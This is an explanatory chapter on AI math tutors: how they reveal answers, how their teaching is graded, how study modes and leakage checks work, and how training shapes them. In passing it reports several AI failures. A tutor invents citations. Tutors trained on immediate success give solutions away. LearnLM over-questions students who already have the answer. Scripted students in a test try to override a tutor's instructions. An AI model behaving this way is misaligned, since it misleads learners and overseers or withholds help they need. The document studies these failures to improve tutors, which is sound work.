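In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a school to collect only the data its purpose needs, limit how long it keeps them, and let families see the records and have errors corrected. Where an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though member states can lower that age to as little as 13. These rules are a reason to keep the record short and to use estimates that a teacher can explain, because a parent who asks why the tutor keeps returning to brackets is entitled to an answer they can understand.

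The EU's AI Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools as high-risk, including when those outcomes are used to steer the student's learning. A tutor that scores Ines's answers and uses the scores to choose her exercises closely fits that description if her school provides it. Under the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The school must assign trained staff to that oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

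The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A school should check which date is in force before it signs a contract. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited schools from using AI to infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A learner model that uses a webcam to detect frustration is therefore illegal in an EU classroom.

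## Judging how the tutor teaches

In the example with Ines's brackets, a program instructed the chatbot not to write the corrected line. Most chatbots run without such a program, so the language model determines how much help to give at every turn. If it answers 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 with "Check your work", Ines may apply the same false rule again and give up. If it writes out 6x + 12 − 2 = 16, she can finish the problem without knowing where the 12 came from. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this the assistance dilemma, a term from Koedinger and Aleven.

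The right amount of help depends on what the tutor has already tried. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) had four people compare pairs of tutor replies to students' mistakes and agree on what made one reply better. They preferred hints and questions over solutions, unless the conversation showed that hints had failed. So if Ines still writes 6x + 4 after two hints, the tutor should show her the step and then have her solve 4(x + 3) = 20 on her own. Cognitive Tutor similarly returns to a skill after giving its final hint.

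### Why training favours full answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the three steps developers usually take to turn a language model into a chatbot. They first train the model on examples of good replies. Next, people compare several replies to the same message, and the developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model until its replies score highly with the reward model, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier version.

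According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), the preferences used to train reward models mostly come from ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. A student with homework due tomorrow will probably give a thumbs up to the reply that finishes it, and the reward model never receives her result on a test three weeks later.

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, tested whether reward models can identify good teaching. They took 482 exchanges in which an expert teacher had improved a novice's reply to a student, and checked which version each model scored higher. Two leading reward models for general chat did only slightly better than guessing, while a small model that the researchers trained on tutoring examples scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Petukhova and Kochmar consider the test easy because many of the novices wrote little more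 than "try again", which makes the failure of the general models more striking. Training a chatbot to score well with those models doesn't encourage it to hold back answers, though the test doesn't show that they prefer full answers.

### What a chatbot does by default

Lee and colleagues measured how much help students get when nobody sets a teaching strategy. In 2024 and 2025, 203 students in an introductory course on artificial intelligence at an American university could use GPT-4o-mini on seven programming assignments. The model's only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers sorted 14,637 of its replies by how much of the task each left to the student.

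| Kind of help | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | Gives a complete solution to the student's own task | 55.2% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
| Hinting | Names the relevant idea or the place of the error | 0.3% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | 2.0% |
| Minimal | Gives no real help, as in a refusal | 2.2% |

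GPT-4o-mini also did the sorting, and it undercounted full solutions. When two of the researchers sorted 300 replies by hand, they found that it had labelled 57 full solutions as explanations and nine explanations as full solutions. If it erred at the same rates throughout, about 65% of all the replies were full solutions. The 300 replies deliberately included extra examples of the rare kinds, but the researchers found two hints and no reply that simply prompted the student to think.

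Some of this help was appropriate, since questions about concepts were the most common kind of message and an explanation is often the best answer to them. But about 40% of the replies to these questions also contained a complete solution to the student's task. Students most often asked the chatbot to write something else after a full solution, and asked another question about a concept after an explanation. These patterns don't establish cause, because students who want to understand may phrase their first request differently. The amount of help added almost nothing to predictions of exam scores, but it varied little, with 95% of replies in the top two categories.

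The results come from one course and one small model, but they give developers a baseline. A tutoring prompt that works should noticeably reduce the number of replies in the first two rows.

### Scoring a single reply

In 2025, more than 50 research teams competed to build software that grades tutors' replies. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) describe the competition in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*. A teacher can use the competition's rubric equally well on a printed conversation. The grader judges whether the tutor notices the student's mistake, locates it, offers correct and relevant guidance, and makes the next step clear, answering "yes", "to some extent" or "no" for each.

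Suppose the chatbot could send Ines either of these replies:

- **Reply A:** "Not quite. The 3 multiplies the 4 as well, so your line should be 6x + 12 − 2 = 16. That gives 6x = 6, so x = 1. Put 1 into the equation to check."
- **Reply B:** "You multiplied the 2x by 3. What else is inside the brackets?"

| Question | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake? | Yes | To some extent: the question is aimed at it, but Ines isn't told that her line is wrong |
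| Locates it? | Yes, it names the 4 | To some extent: it points to the brackets |
| Guides her? | Yes | Yes |
| Clear next step? | Yes, check the answer | Yes, answer the question |

If "yes" scores two points and "to some extent" scores one, Reply A wins by 8 to 6, although it does all the algebra for her. The competition took its four questions from a longer rubric in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024). It left out the question that would count against Reply A, whether the reply reveals the final answer, along with three others about tone, consistency with what the student has said, and whether the reply sounds human. Giving Reply B two more points for withholding the answer would only tie the replies at 8 to 8.

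Petukhova and Kochmar point out that adding up equally weighted criteria often produces ties. Their four judges instead put the criteria in order of importance:

1. The reply is factually correct and relevant.
2. It identifies and locates the mistake, openly or by implication.
3. It uses hints or questions that the student can act on, instead of the solution.
4. It addresses the underlying misconception.
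5. It doesn't reveal the final answer.
6. It is clear and connects to what the student wrote.

Both replies to Ines pass the first two tests, and Reply B does better on the third. A teacher can use the four questions to find out what is wrong with a reply, and the tests, applied in order, to choose between two replies. In both cases the teacher needs to see the earlier turns, because Reply A might be better after several failed hints.

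Even careful graders disagree, so researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which discounts the matches expected by chance. If two graders each mark 80% of replies "yes" at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, kappa is 0.5. Six researchers who each graded the same 83 replies with the competition's rubric reached a kappa of 0.64, which is usually called substantial agreement. Maurya and colleagues did not require their graders to have taught, so a school's own teachers will probably disagree with some of the published grades.

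### Models that solve well and teach badly

Macina and colleagues compared eight models on both skills. The models solved school word problems, looked for the first wrong step in students' solutions, and wrote the next reply in conversations with a student. The reward model trained on tutoring then compared each reply with the one a human teacher had written.

| Model | Problems solved | First wrong step found | Reply scored above the teacher's | The same, in longer conversations |
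|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 57% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 56% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 37% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 47% | 6% | 5% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 39% | 39% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 29% | 61% | 46% |
| ScienceTutor 7B | 62% | 29% | 37% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 41% | 64% | 45% |

Across the eight models, problem-solving ability hardly predicted teaching score (the correlation was about −0.06), and the smallest model solved the fewest problems but tied for the best teaching score. Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two skills, but the evidence for it comes mainly from specialised models. SocraticLM is a version of Qwen2.5-Math with further training in asking guiding questions. Its teaching score rose from 6% to 39%, while its problem-solving score fell from 88% to 73%. LearnLM did well on both.

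The teaching score is also biased, because the reward model learned to rate questions and hints above anything that contains part of the solution. A tutor that never stops asking questions could therefore score very well. In the British trial of LearnLM, the most common reason human tutors edited its drafts was that it kept questioning students who already had the answer.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, but *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, March 2026) still found that leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers and struggled to apply teaching principles in longer conversations.

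### Students who press for shortcuts

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and GPT-5 mini on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from scripted students who wanted a shortcut. In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A good tutor has the student put 2 into the equation, while a harmful one replies that x is 5 and writes out the solution. Three language models voted on whether each reply did harm in any of 11 categories, such as bypassing the student's thinking or weakening the student's ability to check work.

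In single exchanges on physics and chemistry, each of the ten open models had a harm rate above 60% in at least five categories. GPT-5 mini exceeded 60% in only two categories in physics and three in chemistry. The models gave away answers less often. Two of the most restrained did so in 14% to 16% of single replies, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 38% of its chemistry replies. All the models scored close to zero for challenging the student. The harm rates are much higher than the rates of giving away answers because the harm categories also cover effects such as shallow learning, which a grader can only guess at from the text.

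The paper's most prominent result is a rise in "pedagogical" harm from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations of five to eight turns. This is only one of 11 categories of harm, and it covers excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment, which are hard to see in a single reply. Averaged over all 11 categories, harm rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. The students in the longer conversations also pressed harder with each message, so conversation length may not be the cause. Misleading or invented content fell from about 61% to 12%.

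Software had removed every student message that didn't invite bad teaching, so these rates don't estimate ordinary use. Short tests can miss such failures. In physics, GPT-5 mini undermined students' motivation in 33% of single exchanges and 98% of conversations, the highest rate of any model. A school should therefore have a few testers keep asking for the answer for at least eight turns.

### How well software grades teaching

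Both benchmarks use software to grade replies because having people read thousands of them is expensive. The 2025 competition measured how well software can do this for each question in the rubric. Its entries graded 1,547 replies that people had already graded.

| Question | Agreement with people if software always gives the commonest grade | Agreement of the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake? | 74% | 88% |
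| Locates it? | 58% | 77% |
| Guides the student? | 53% | 71% |
| Clear next step? | 49% | 76% |

The 88% is only 14 points above the 74% that a program could reach by answering "yes" every time. Guidance, which matters most to teaching, was the hardest to grade. These scores are also the best of 86 to 153 entries per question, so a grader chosen in advance would probably do worse.

Other work shows the same weakness. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a language model's scores with those of eight people who had tutored mathematics. The correlation was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was and 0.53 for how human it sounded. Petukhova and Kochmar asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the better of two replies. The models matched people's choices 58% to 66% of the time, when chance would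 be about 50%. A far smaller model that the researchers trained for this task reached 74%.

Graders do better with narrow questions and an expert's answer for comparison. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of models on language-teaching tasks, gives its grader both, and the grader's verdicts on 326 criteria agreed with those of teaching practitioners at a kappa of 0.75. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a grader with an expert's reference answer reached 0.66 on 100 replies. These tasks differ from judging hints, so the comparison is rough, but it is easier to grade "Does the reply state that x = 1?" than "Is this good scaffolding?"

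Adding more language models as graders is a limited safeguard. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. When five models judged the quality of answers, their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other, but on two more subjective scales it was only 58% and 66% as high. The three-model vote in *SafeTutors* could hide such shared errors, although Hazra and colleagues also had two doctoral students with teaching experience label a sample, and report a kappa of 0.76.

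A school that wants to automate grading can have two teachers and the software grade the same 100 replies, then calculate agreement separately for each question. Teachers should keep grading any question where the software agrees with them much less than they agree with each other.

### Teachers who preferred the language model

Unlike most of the evidence above, one blind comparison favoured a language-model tutor. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 35 people with teaching experience 210 pairs of text conversations. Each pair covered one word problem, with a human tutor in one conversation and a tutor built on GPT-4 in the other. The judges did not know that any software was involved. They rated the GPT-4 tutor higher on engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness, though its lead on engagement was small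 enough to be chance. On empathy, 80% of the judges chose the GPT-4 tutor more often than the human.

In this tutor, a program around GPT-4 guided each step and prevented the model from giving incorrect feedback. The researchers added this protection because GPT-4o on its own had made an error on 6 of 30 problems, although a smaller comparison using GPT-4o alone produced similar ratings. A language model played the student in every conversation with both tutors.

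The judges also saw only the first five turns and often disagreed with one another. They rated the GPT-4 tutor more concise, yet its full conversation was longer in 135 of the 210 pairs. Their ratings therefore describe how a tutor comes across at the start, which matters for keeping a student's attention, but not whether it helps the student finish efficiently. Three language models that judged the same pairs favoured the GPT-4 tutor far more heavily than the people did.

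Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, reached a similar conclusion from the competition's data. They added up the four grades for 2,444 replies by expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models from 2024 or earlier. The larger models scored close to the experts on average, and the novices scored well below them. But the models wrote longer, more polite and harder-to-read replies, and they pressed students less to check an answer or explain their reasoning. Grades tended to be higher for replies that pressed for accuracy and reasoning, and lower for more polite ones.

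Their total leaves out whether the reply reveals the answer, the same gap that let Reply A beat Reply B. Maurya and colleagues used the full rubric to grade a smaller set of replies from the same seven models, and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were good at finding mistakes but revealed answers too often. "Near expert" therefore applies to diagnosing and explaining a mistake, but much less to leaving the student something to do.

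High ratings are good evidence that a tutor's replies are clear, relevant and kind, and low ratings make it easy to reject a tutor before any student uses it. But ratings can't show that students learn. Adak and colleagues found that 76 of the 88 studies they examined had evidence at least as strong as ratings of teaching quality, but only 10 measured learning in people, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

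Without running a trial, a school can get somewhat closer to measuring learning by recording what students do after each reply. If Ines answers Reply B with "the 4, so 12" and corrects her line, the hint worked at least for that step. If most students answer such questions with "just tell me", the tutor is failing them, even if teachers rate its questions highly.

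## Changing how the tutor teaches

Developers can change how much of an answer a chatbot gives away by writing better instructions, adding software that limits the language model's replies, or training the model. It makes sense to test how well instructions work first, because they take an afternoon to write and training requires thousands of conversations.

### Writing the instructions

A tutoring prompt for Ines might read:

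> Ines is 13 and is learning to solve linear equations. Her problem and a checked solution are below. Find the first line of her work that does not follow from the line before it, and ask one short question about it. Do not write the corrected line until two hints have failed. If you do write it, give her a similar equation to solve alone. If she asks for the answer, ask what she has tried. When her line is correct, tell her so and move on.

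Most of these rules address failures that researchers have observed, such as models giving solutions too early and LearnLM tending to question students who already had the answer.

Detailed instructions make a large difference to current models. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) had models tutor a simulated student in 100 situations taken from real tutoring conversations. Each model tutored once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that stated the grading criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the conversations from 0 to 1.

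| Model | Pushes the student to reason: plain prompt | With criteria | Avoids helping too much: plain prompt | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The longer prompt included the marking scheme, so these gains partly measure how well a model can meet criteria it has been given. They still show that a strong model can teach quite differently from how it teaches by default.

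A model's default behavior often persists in real use. In *PATS*, Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) read 281 conversations from a high school in Verona, where language students had used a GPT-4o tutor for homework since March 2025. The tutor mostly just answered their questions, whoever the student was.

### Study modes

Companies now offer tutoring instructions that students can switch on. OpenAI released study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), OpenAI wrote the mode's instructions with teachers, scientists and pedagogy specialists. In this mode, ChatGPT asks questions, explains in steps and checks the student's understanding. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* advises students to begin by stating their level, subject and exact topic.

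Study mode now works on every ChatGPT plan and with every model, but a student can leave it by pressing Backspace next to the word "Study" in the message box. It is also unavailable in temporary chats, projects and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), so a teacher who builds a GPT for a class has to write the tutoring rules into it.

Google's Guided Learning in Gemini and Anthropic's learning mode in Claude, both from 2025, take the same approach. When a student selects the option, the chatbot breaks the problem into steps and asks questions. A student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chat. Companies change these options often, so teachers should check in a student account whether the option still exists and how to turn it off.

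Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own team accepts that the standard ChatGPT can serve as an "answer machine". Students can easily switch back to that version from study mode, so study mode suits those who have decided to work through a problem but does little for those who only want the answer. A school that wants the tutor's rules to hold during lessons has to use a platform where students can't edit those rules, though students can still open another chatbot at home.

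### Choosing the teaching move before the model writes

When a tutor relies on a prompt alone, the language model decides when a hint has failed. Ordinary software can make that decision instead and pass the model one instruction per turn. The tutor in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) divides a word problem into steps and starts each step with vague help. In one example, the first hint is to calculate the total cost, the second is to add 200 and 250, and the third gives the answer, 450. The software moves to more specific help only when the student fails. A student can therefore get the answer by typing "don't know" twice, so this tutor, like Cognitive Tutor, should bring the same skill up again later.

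*Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring* (Puech, Macina and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses more information to choose each teaching move. After each message, a language model labels the student's mistake, request and emotional state, and the stage of the conversation. A graph drawn up with learning scientists then determines the next move from these labels and the tutor's previous move. Each move has its own short prompt text, which the software gives to GPT-4o to write the reply. A teacher can read and change the graph, which is much harder to do with the teaching patterns a model learned in training.

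They used the graph to teach by productive failure, in which students explore an open-ended problem before anyone explains how to solve it. The tutor gave hints when students were stuck and otherwise asked them to explain or extend their ideas. In a test with 17 high-school students in Singapore, the tutor kept to this plan. The researchers measured the tutor's behaviour, not whether the students learned more. Like knowledge tracing from conversations, the design depends on correct labels.

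Rooein and colleagues also used one component to choose a teaching strategy and another to write the reply. The first picked from 17 strategies, such as role-play or step-by-step help, to suit the student's personality. Teachers preferred this tutor to two simpler ones. But language models played the students, and the tutor received a description of each student's personality in advance. A school would have to collect that information from children, which is hard to justify on this evidence.

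The same separation works for choosing topics. The chatbots that Tio and colleagues tested rarely brought a simulated student to mastery of a whole topic on their own. They did better when a small program chose the subtopic and the language model only conducted the dialogue. The program learned by trial and error, gaining 10 points when the student mastered the topic and losing 0.1 for every turn. It practised on simulated students whose chance of a right answer rose steadily with practice. The students in the final test were simulated by the same rule, which favoured the program.

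### Stopping replies that reveal the answer

A model with good instructions will still give away some answers, so some developers check each reply before the student receives it. They first have to decide what counts as giving the answer away. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts a reply as a leak if it states the answer (x = 1), does the decisive calculation, such as telling Ines that the 4 becomes 12, or narrows the question so far that she has nothing left to work out, as in "What is 3 times 4?" The same replies are harmless when the tutor has decided to show a worked solution, so the check has to take that decision into account.

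The tutor in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, which Yusuf Pisan built for two university programming courses, limits each reply to a rung on a ladder of help:

| Rung | Most help the tutor may give |
|---|---|
| 0 | Encouragement |
| 1 | A clearer statement of the problem |
| 2 | A pointer to the relevant concept or slide |
| 3 | A leading question about the next step |
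| 4 | A description of the approach in words |
| 5 | A worked example of a different problem |
| 6 | An outline of the code with the key lines blank |
| 7 | The full solution |

Ordinary code uses the student's record to set the highest rung allowed. Students with low mastery can get more help, and almost none is available during a mastery exam. This code never processes the student's message, so a student can't raise the limit by claiming that a teaching assistant allowed it. Only an instructor can unlock rung 7.

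The language model then drafts a reply. A program removes any solution code, and on risky turns a second language model checks whether the draft exceeds the limit. The second model receives the draft, the limit and the retrieved course material but not the student's message, so the student can't argue with it either. If the draft exceeds the limit, the first model rewrites it once. If the program finds solution code in the rewrite, the student gets a standard pointer instead.

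Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students. Some wanted honest help, while others demanded the code, falsely claimed to have permission or tried to override the tutor's instructions. A stronger model graded the replies. At first, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit, and the second model sent back 43% of the replies written for honest students. After several rounds of fixes, every reply stayed within the limit and the second model sent back none of those written for honest students.

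The faults became subtler with each round. The tutor first leaked fragments of code, and later it named the exact bug in words, telling a student to use "less than" instead of "less than or equal". An instruction to support every statement with course material also led it to invent citations when the search returned nothing relevant. Anyone tuning a tutor should record why the checker rejected each reply, because a pass rate alone would not have revealed these causes.

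The final result covers only about two dozen scripted turns. Even if none of 24 replies goes too far, the true rate of such replies could still be as high as 12%. Pisan had also used the same kinds of scripted turns to find the faults, so a fair test would use new messages. No real students took part.

A tutor for Ines could use an algebra program as the first check. The program would extract every equation from the draft and block any new one with the solution x = 1, unless the tutor has decided to show a step. This would catch 6x + 12 − 2 = 16 but miss "the second number should be twelve", so the second model would still be needed.

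Blocking too much also does harm. A student who gets only vague replies will probably switch to an ordinary chatbot, which is why Pisan counted rewriting replies to honest students as a failure. One alternative is a second model that improves weak replies as well as removing answers. In *FairTutor* (2026), a tutor with such a critic gave direct answers to 3 of 50 queries, compared with 7 for the cheap model alone. That difference could easily be chance, but the drop in weak scaffolding from 18 cases to 1 is unlikely to be. An expensive model without the critic also gave some direct answers.

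### Training on examples of tutoring

Developers who run an open model on their own computers can directly change how it teaches. The least invasive way is to adjust the model's internal calculations while it writes, without changing its weights. *PIVOT* (2026) does this by finding numerical patterns that correspond to particular teaching moves, which a developer can then strengthen, weaken or combine. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't give to users of their chatbots.

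Training changes the model's weights. In the simplest kind, the model learns to imitate examples of tutoring, so it picks up whatever habits they contain. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on human tutors' replies, many of which only told the student to try again. GPT-4o's rating of the model's teaching fell from 7.2 to 4.7 out of 10. Training on replies by GPT-4o raised the rating to 8.9.

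Training a model to imitate tutoring conversations can also weaken its mathematics. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated tutoring conversations that automatic judges had approved. Its score fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on school word problems and from 75.4% to 66.0% on harder mathematics problems. It also gave answers away more often, in 36% of conversations compared with 29% before training.

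Training on the students' side of a conversation carries a further risk, because students write false statements. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024), Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk trained two versions of Vicuna, an early open model, on 648 simulated conversations about college biology, then tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular false beliefs.

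| Training | Smaller Vicuna (7B) | Larger Vicuna (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| Tutors' turns | 34.6% | 34.8% |
| Students' turns | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Students' turns, with markers around them | 29.3% | 27.9% |

Markers showing where a student's words began and ended restored only part of the loss. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the drop may not be the same size in current models. The safest practice is to train the model to produce only the tutor's turns. Students' messages can stay in the conversation as context. Developers should also repeat their accuracy tests after any training, since Qwen got worse at mathematics even when it wasn't trained to imitate students.

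### Training on predicted success

Preference training trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more probable. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues built such pairs automatically. At each of about 3,000 moments in tutoring conversations, they collected up to four possible replies from a human tutor and several language models. For each reply, one model predicted whether the student's next answer would be right, and GPT-4o scored the reply against a teaching rubric. They weighted the two scores equally and paired replies whose combined scores differed enough.

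After this training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote replies with a 65% predicted chance of a right answer from the student, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. Its rubric score was almost the same as GPT-4o's, at 9.37 against 9.40. Giving more weight to the student's predicted success generally lowered the rubric score.

One example shows where the improvement came from. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and a student calculating her profit forgets to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o worked out the cost and profit for half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total, which had a 59% predicted chance of success. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?", which had an 84% predicted chance. That question is a sensible next step, but the same reward would also favour asking Ines for 3 times 4 every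 time.

The human evaluation only weakly supports the prediction. Two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to produce a correct answer, and on average they ranked the trained tutor's replies highest. But their rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06), and nobody tested the tutor on real students.

### Reinforcement learning with simulated students

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues judged whole conversations instead of single replies. Qwen2.5-7B tutored a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, on mathematics problems that the student usually got wrong. It held eight conversations about each problem, and training made the kinds of reply in the higher-scoring conversations more probable. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for the result instead of from examples to copy. The score was:

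- Reward = S + (J − 1) × λ

Here S is the student's success rate on the problem after the conversation. J is 1 if all the automatic judges accept the teaching and 0 if any rejects it, for example for revealing the answer. The developer sets λ, the penalty for a rejection.

Suppose a student gets the problem right 90% of the time when the tutor tells them the answer and 60% of the time when it gives only hints. The judges accept the hints, but one objects to telling, which subtracts λ from the reward. With λ = 0, the reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.6 for hinting, so the tutor learns to tell the answer. With λ = 0.5, the reward for telling falls to 0.4, while the reward for hinting stays at 0.6. Hinting has the higher reward when λ is above 0.3.

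Dividing the formula by 1 + λ doesn't change which conversation scores higher, and it shows how much each part counts. Immediate success has a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and the judges have the rest. The researchers trained a tutor at each of six settings and tested it on 500 new problems:

| λ | Weight on immediate success | Conversations that revealed the solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
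|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 5.4% | 21.2 points |
| 1.25 | 44% | 15.1% | 29.1 points |
| 1.0 | 50% | 18.4% | 24.7 points |
| 0.75 | 57% | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| 0 | 100% | 89.5% | 36.2 points |

Before training, the model revealed the solution in 29.3% of conversations, so training it only for immediate success tripled the leakage. Leakage doesn't rise evenly across the middle rows, probably because results vary between training runs, so a developer has to measure it after training rather than predict it from λ.

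The simulated student's success rate is a poor measure of learning here, because the student retries the same problem with the whole conversation still in its context window and can copy the answer. Macina and colleagues' new training method, Eduardo, removes both advantages. The student attempts a similar problem with different numbers or a different story, and the software hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student can use only its own earlier messages. The tutor also gets a fixed penalty if it states something false or gives away the solution.

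When the researchers trained a small model without the penalty, the tutor gave the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalty. The student's gain was almost identical (0.23 and 0.25 on their scale). Without the penalty, giving the solution no longer earned extra reward, but it didn't reduce the reward either, so the tutor kept doing it. The researchers ran each version only once, on their smallest model, so the exact figures could change.

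The same experiments show why leakage rates from different papers are hard to compare. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B revealed solutions in 29% of conversations in the 2025 test and 93% in the 2026 one. The newer test used a different judge and counted replies that left the student only trivial work, which probably explains much of the gap. On the newer test, the tutor from the 2025 project leaked solutions in 83% of conversations. Buyers would therefore do better to run all the candidate tutors through one test than to rely on advertised rates.

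The largest version of Eduardo, with 27 billion parameters, asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0% before training. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of moves. But it stopped giving students work to do alone, because each training conversation covered a single problem and the benefits of independent practice never appeared within it. A separate program would have to assign that practice.

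With a plain prompt, this version scored higher than the commercial models on scaffolding and on avoiding too much help. It also wrote far less hidden reasoning before each reply, which should make it faster. When the prompt stated the criteria, the commercial models scored higher on avoiding too much help (0.91 to 0.97, against 0.86) and on making students reason (0.79 to 0.92, against 0.67). Most schools will therefore get better teaching from a strong commercial model with a careful prompt. Training makes more sense for developers who need a cheap model that runs on their own computers and keeps student data there.

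### How Google trained LearnLM

For LearnLM, Google trained Gemini to follow instructions about teaching instead of fixing one teaching style. *LearnLM* (2024) calls this pedagogical instruction following. A teacher can ask for hints in one lesson and worked examples in the next. Puech and colleagues note that this approach still requires a great deal of artificial training data and expensive training alongside Google's general model. Few other developers could afford to copy it.

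Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that two LearnLM models revealed the solution in 0.9% and 2.6% of conversations, but the simulated student's success rate rose by only 4.3 and 1.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that LearnLM holds back even when a student needs more direct help.

Google also had educators compare chatbots as tutors in *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025). Several strongly preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-4o, and a language teacher complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers". These models are now old, and Google was judging its own product.

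### How simulated students differ from real ones

Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of conversations, far more than any school could supply, so a language model usually plays the student. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 15 trained a tutor and 14 used simulated students for training or testing. If the simulated student behaves unlike a child, the tutor learns to teach in ways that suit the simulation rather than children.

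*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real middle-school students who were talking with human tutors on the Eedi platform. At each point the model had to write the student's next message. When the real student had made a mistake, prompted models made the same mistake only 1% to 3% of the time, and models trained on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even when its prompt included a summary of how that student behaved in the whole conversation.

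Nobody could predict every mistake a student makes, so models shouldn't be expected to score perfectly. But models prompted to act as students also answered correctly too often, asked for information more than real students did and rarely went off topic. They wrote about 11 words per message when copying the style of an example conversation, while real students wrote about 4. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while one model wrote, "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

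A simulated Ines would therefore probably correct 6x + 4 after one hint and explain her reasoning in a full sentence, while the real Ines may write "ok" or repeat the mistake. A tutor trained on the simulated student gets little practice deciding what to do when the second hint fails, which is when the amount of help matters most.

Macina and colleagues did not ask their simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, to play a role, so its mistakes were its own, though they were still a language model's mistakes and not a 13-year-old's. The student's gains were also a poor measure of tutor quality. Two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while every competent tutor produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the gain came from the student trying the problem.

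Eduardo's results also suggest that its largest version, which was the strongest before training, may have learned partly to suit simulated students. The researchers compared its replies with those of human teachers in two sets of conversations. In the set where GPT-3.5 played the students, training raised the share of the model's replies that scored above the teacher's from 82% to 89%. In the set with real students from Eedi, the share went from 84% to 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. Smaller versions improved on both sets, so the training did teach them something general.

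Better simulated students may help, and projects such as *StudentSim* (2026) train models specifically for this role. Until simulated students make the mistakes that children make, developers should save real student messages for testing, especially short, confused and repeated ones. Teachers can then judge whether the training was worth its cost by comparing the trained tutor's replies with those of the untrained model given a good prompt, without knowing which is which.

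## Testing whether students learn

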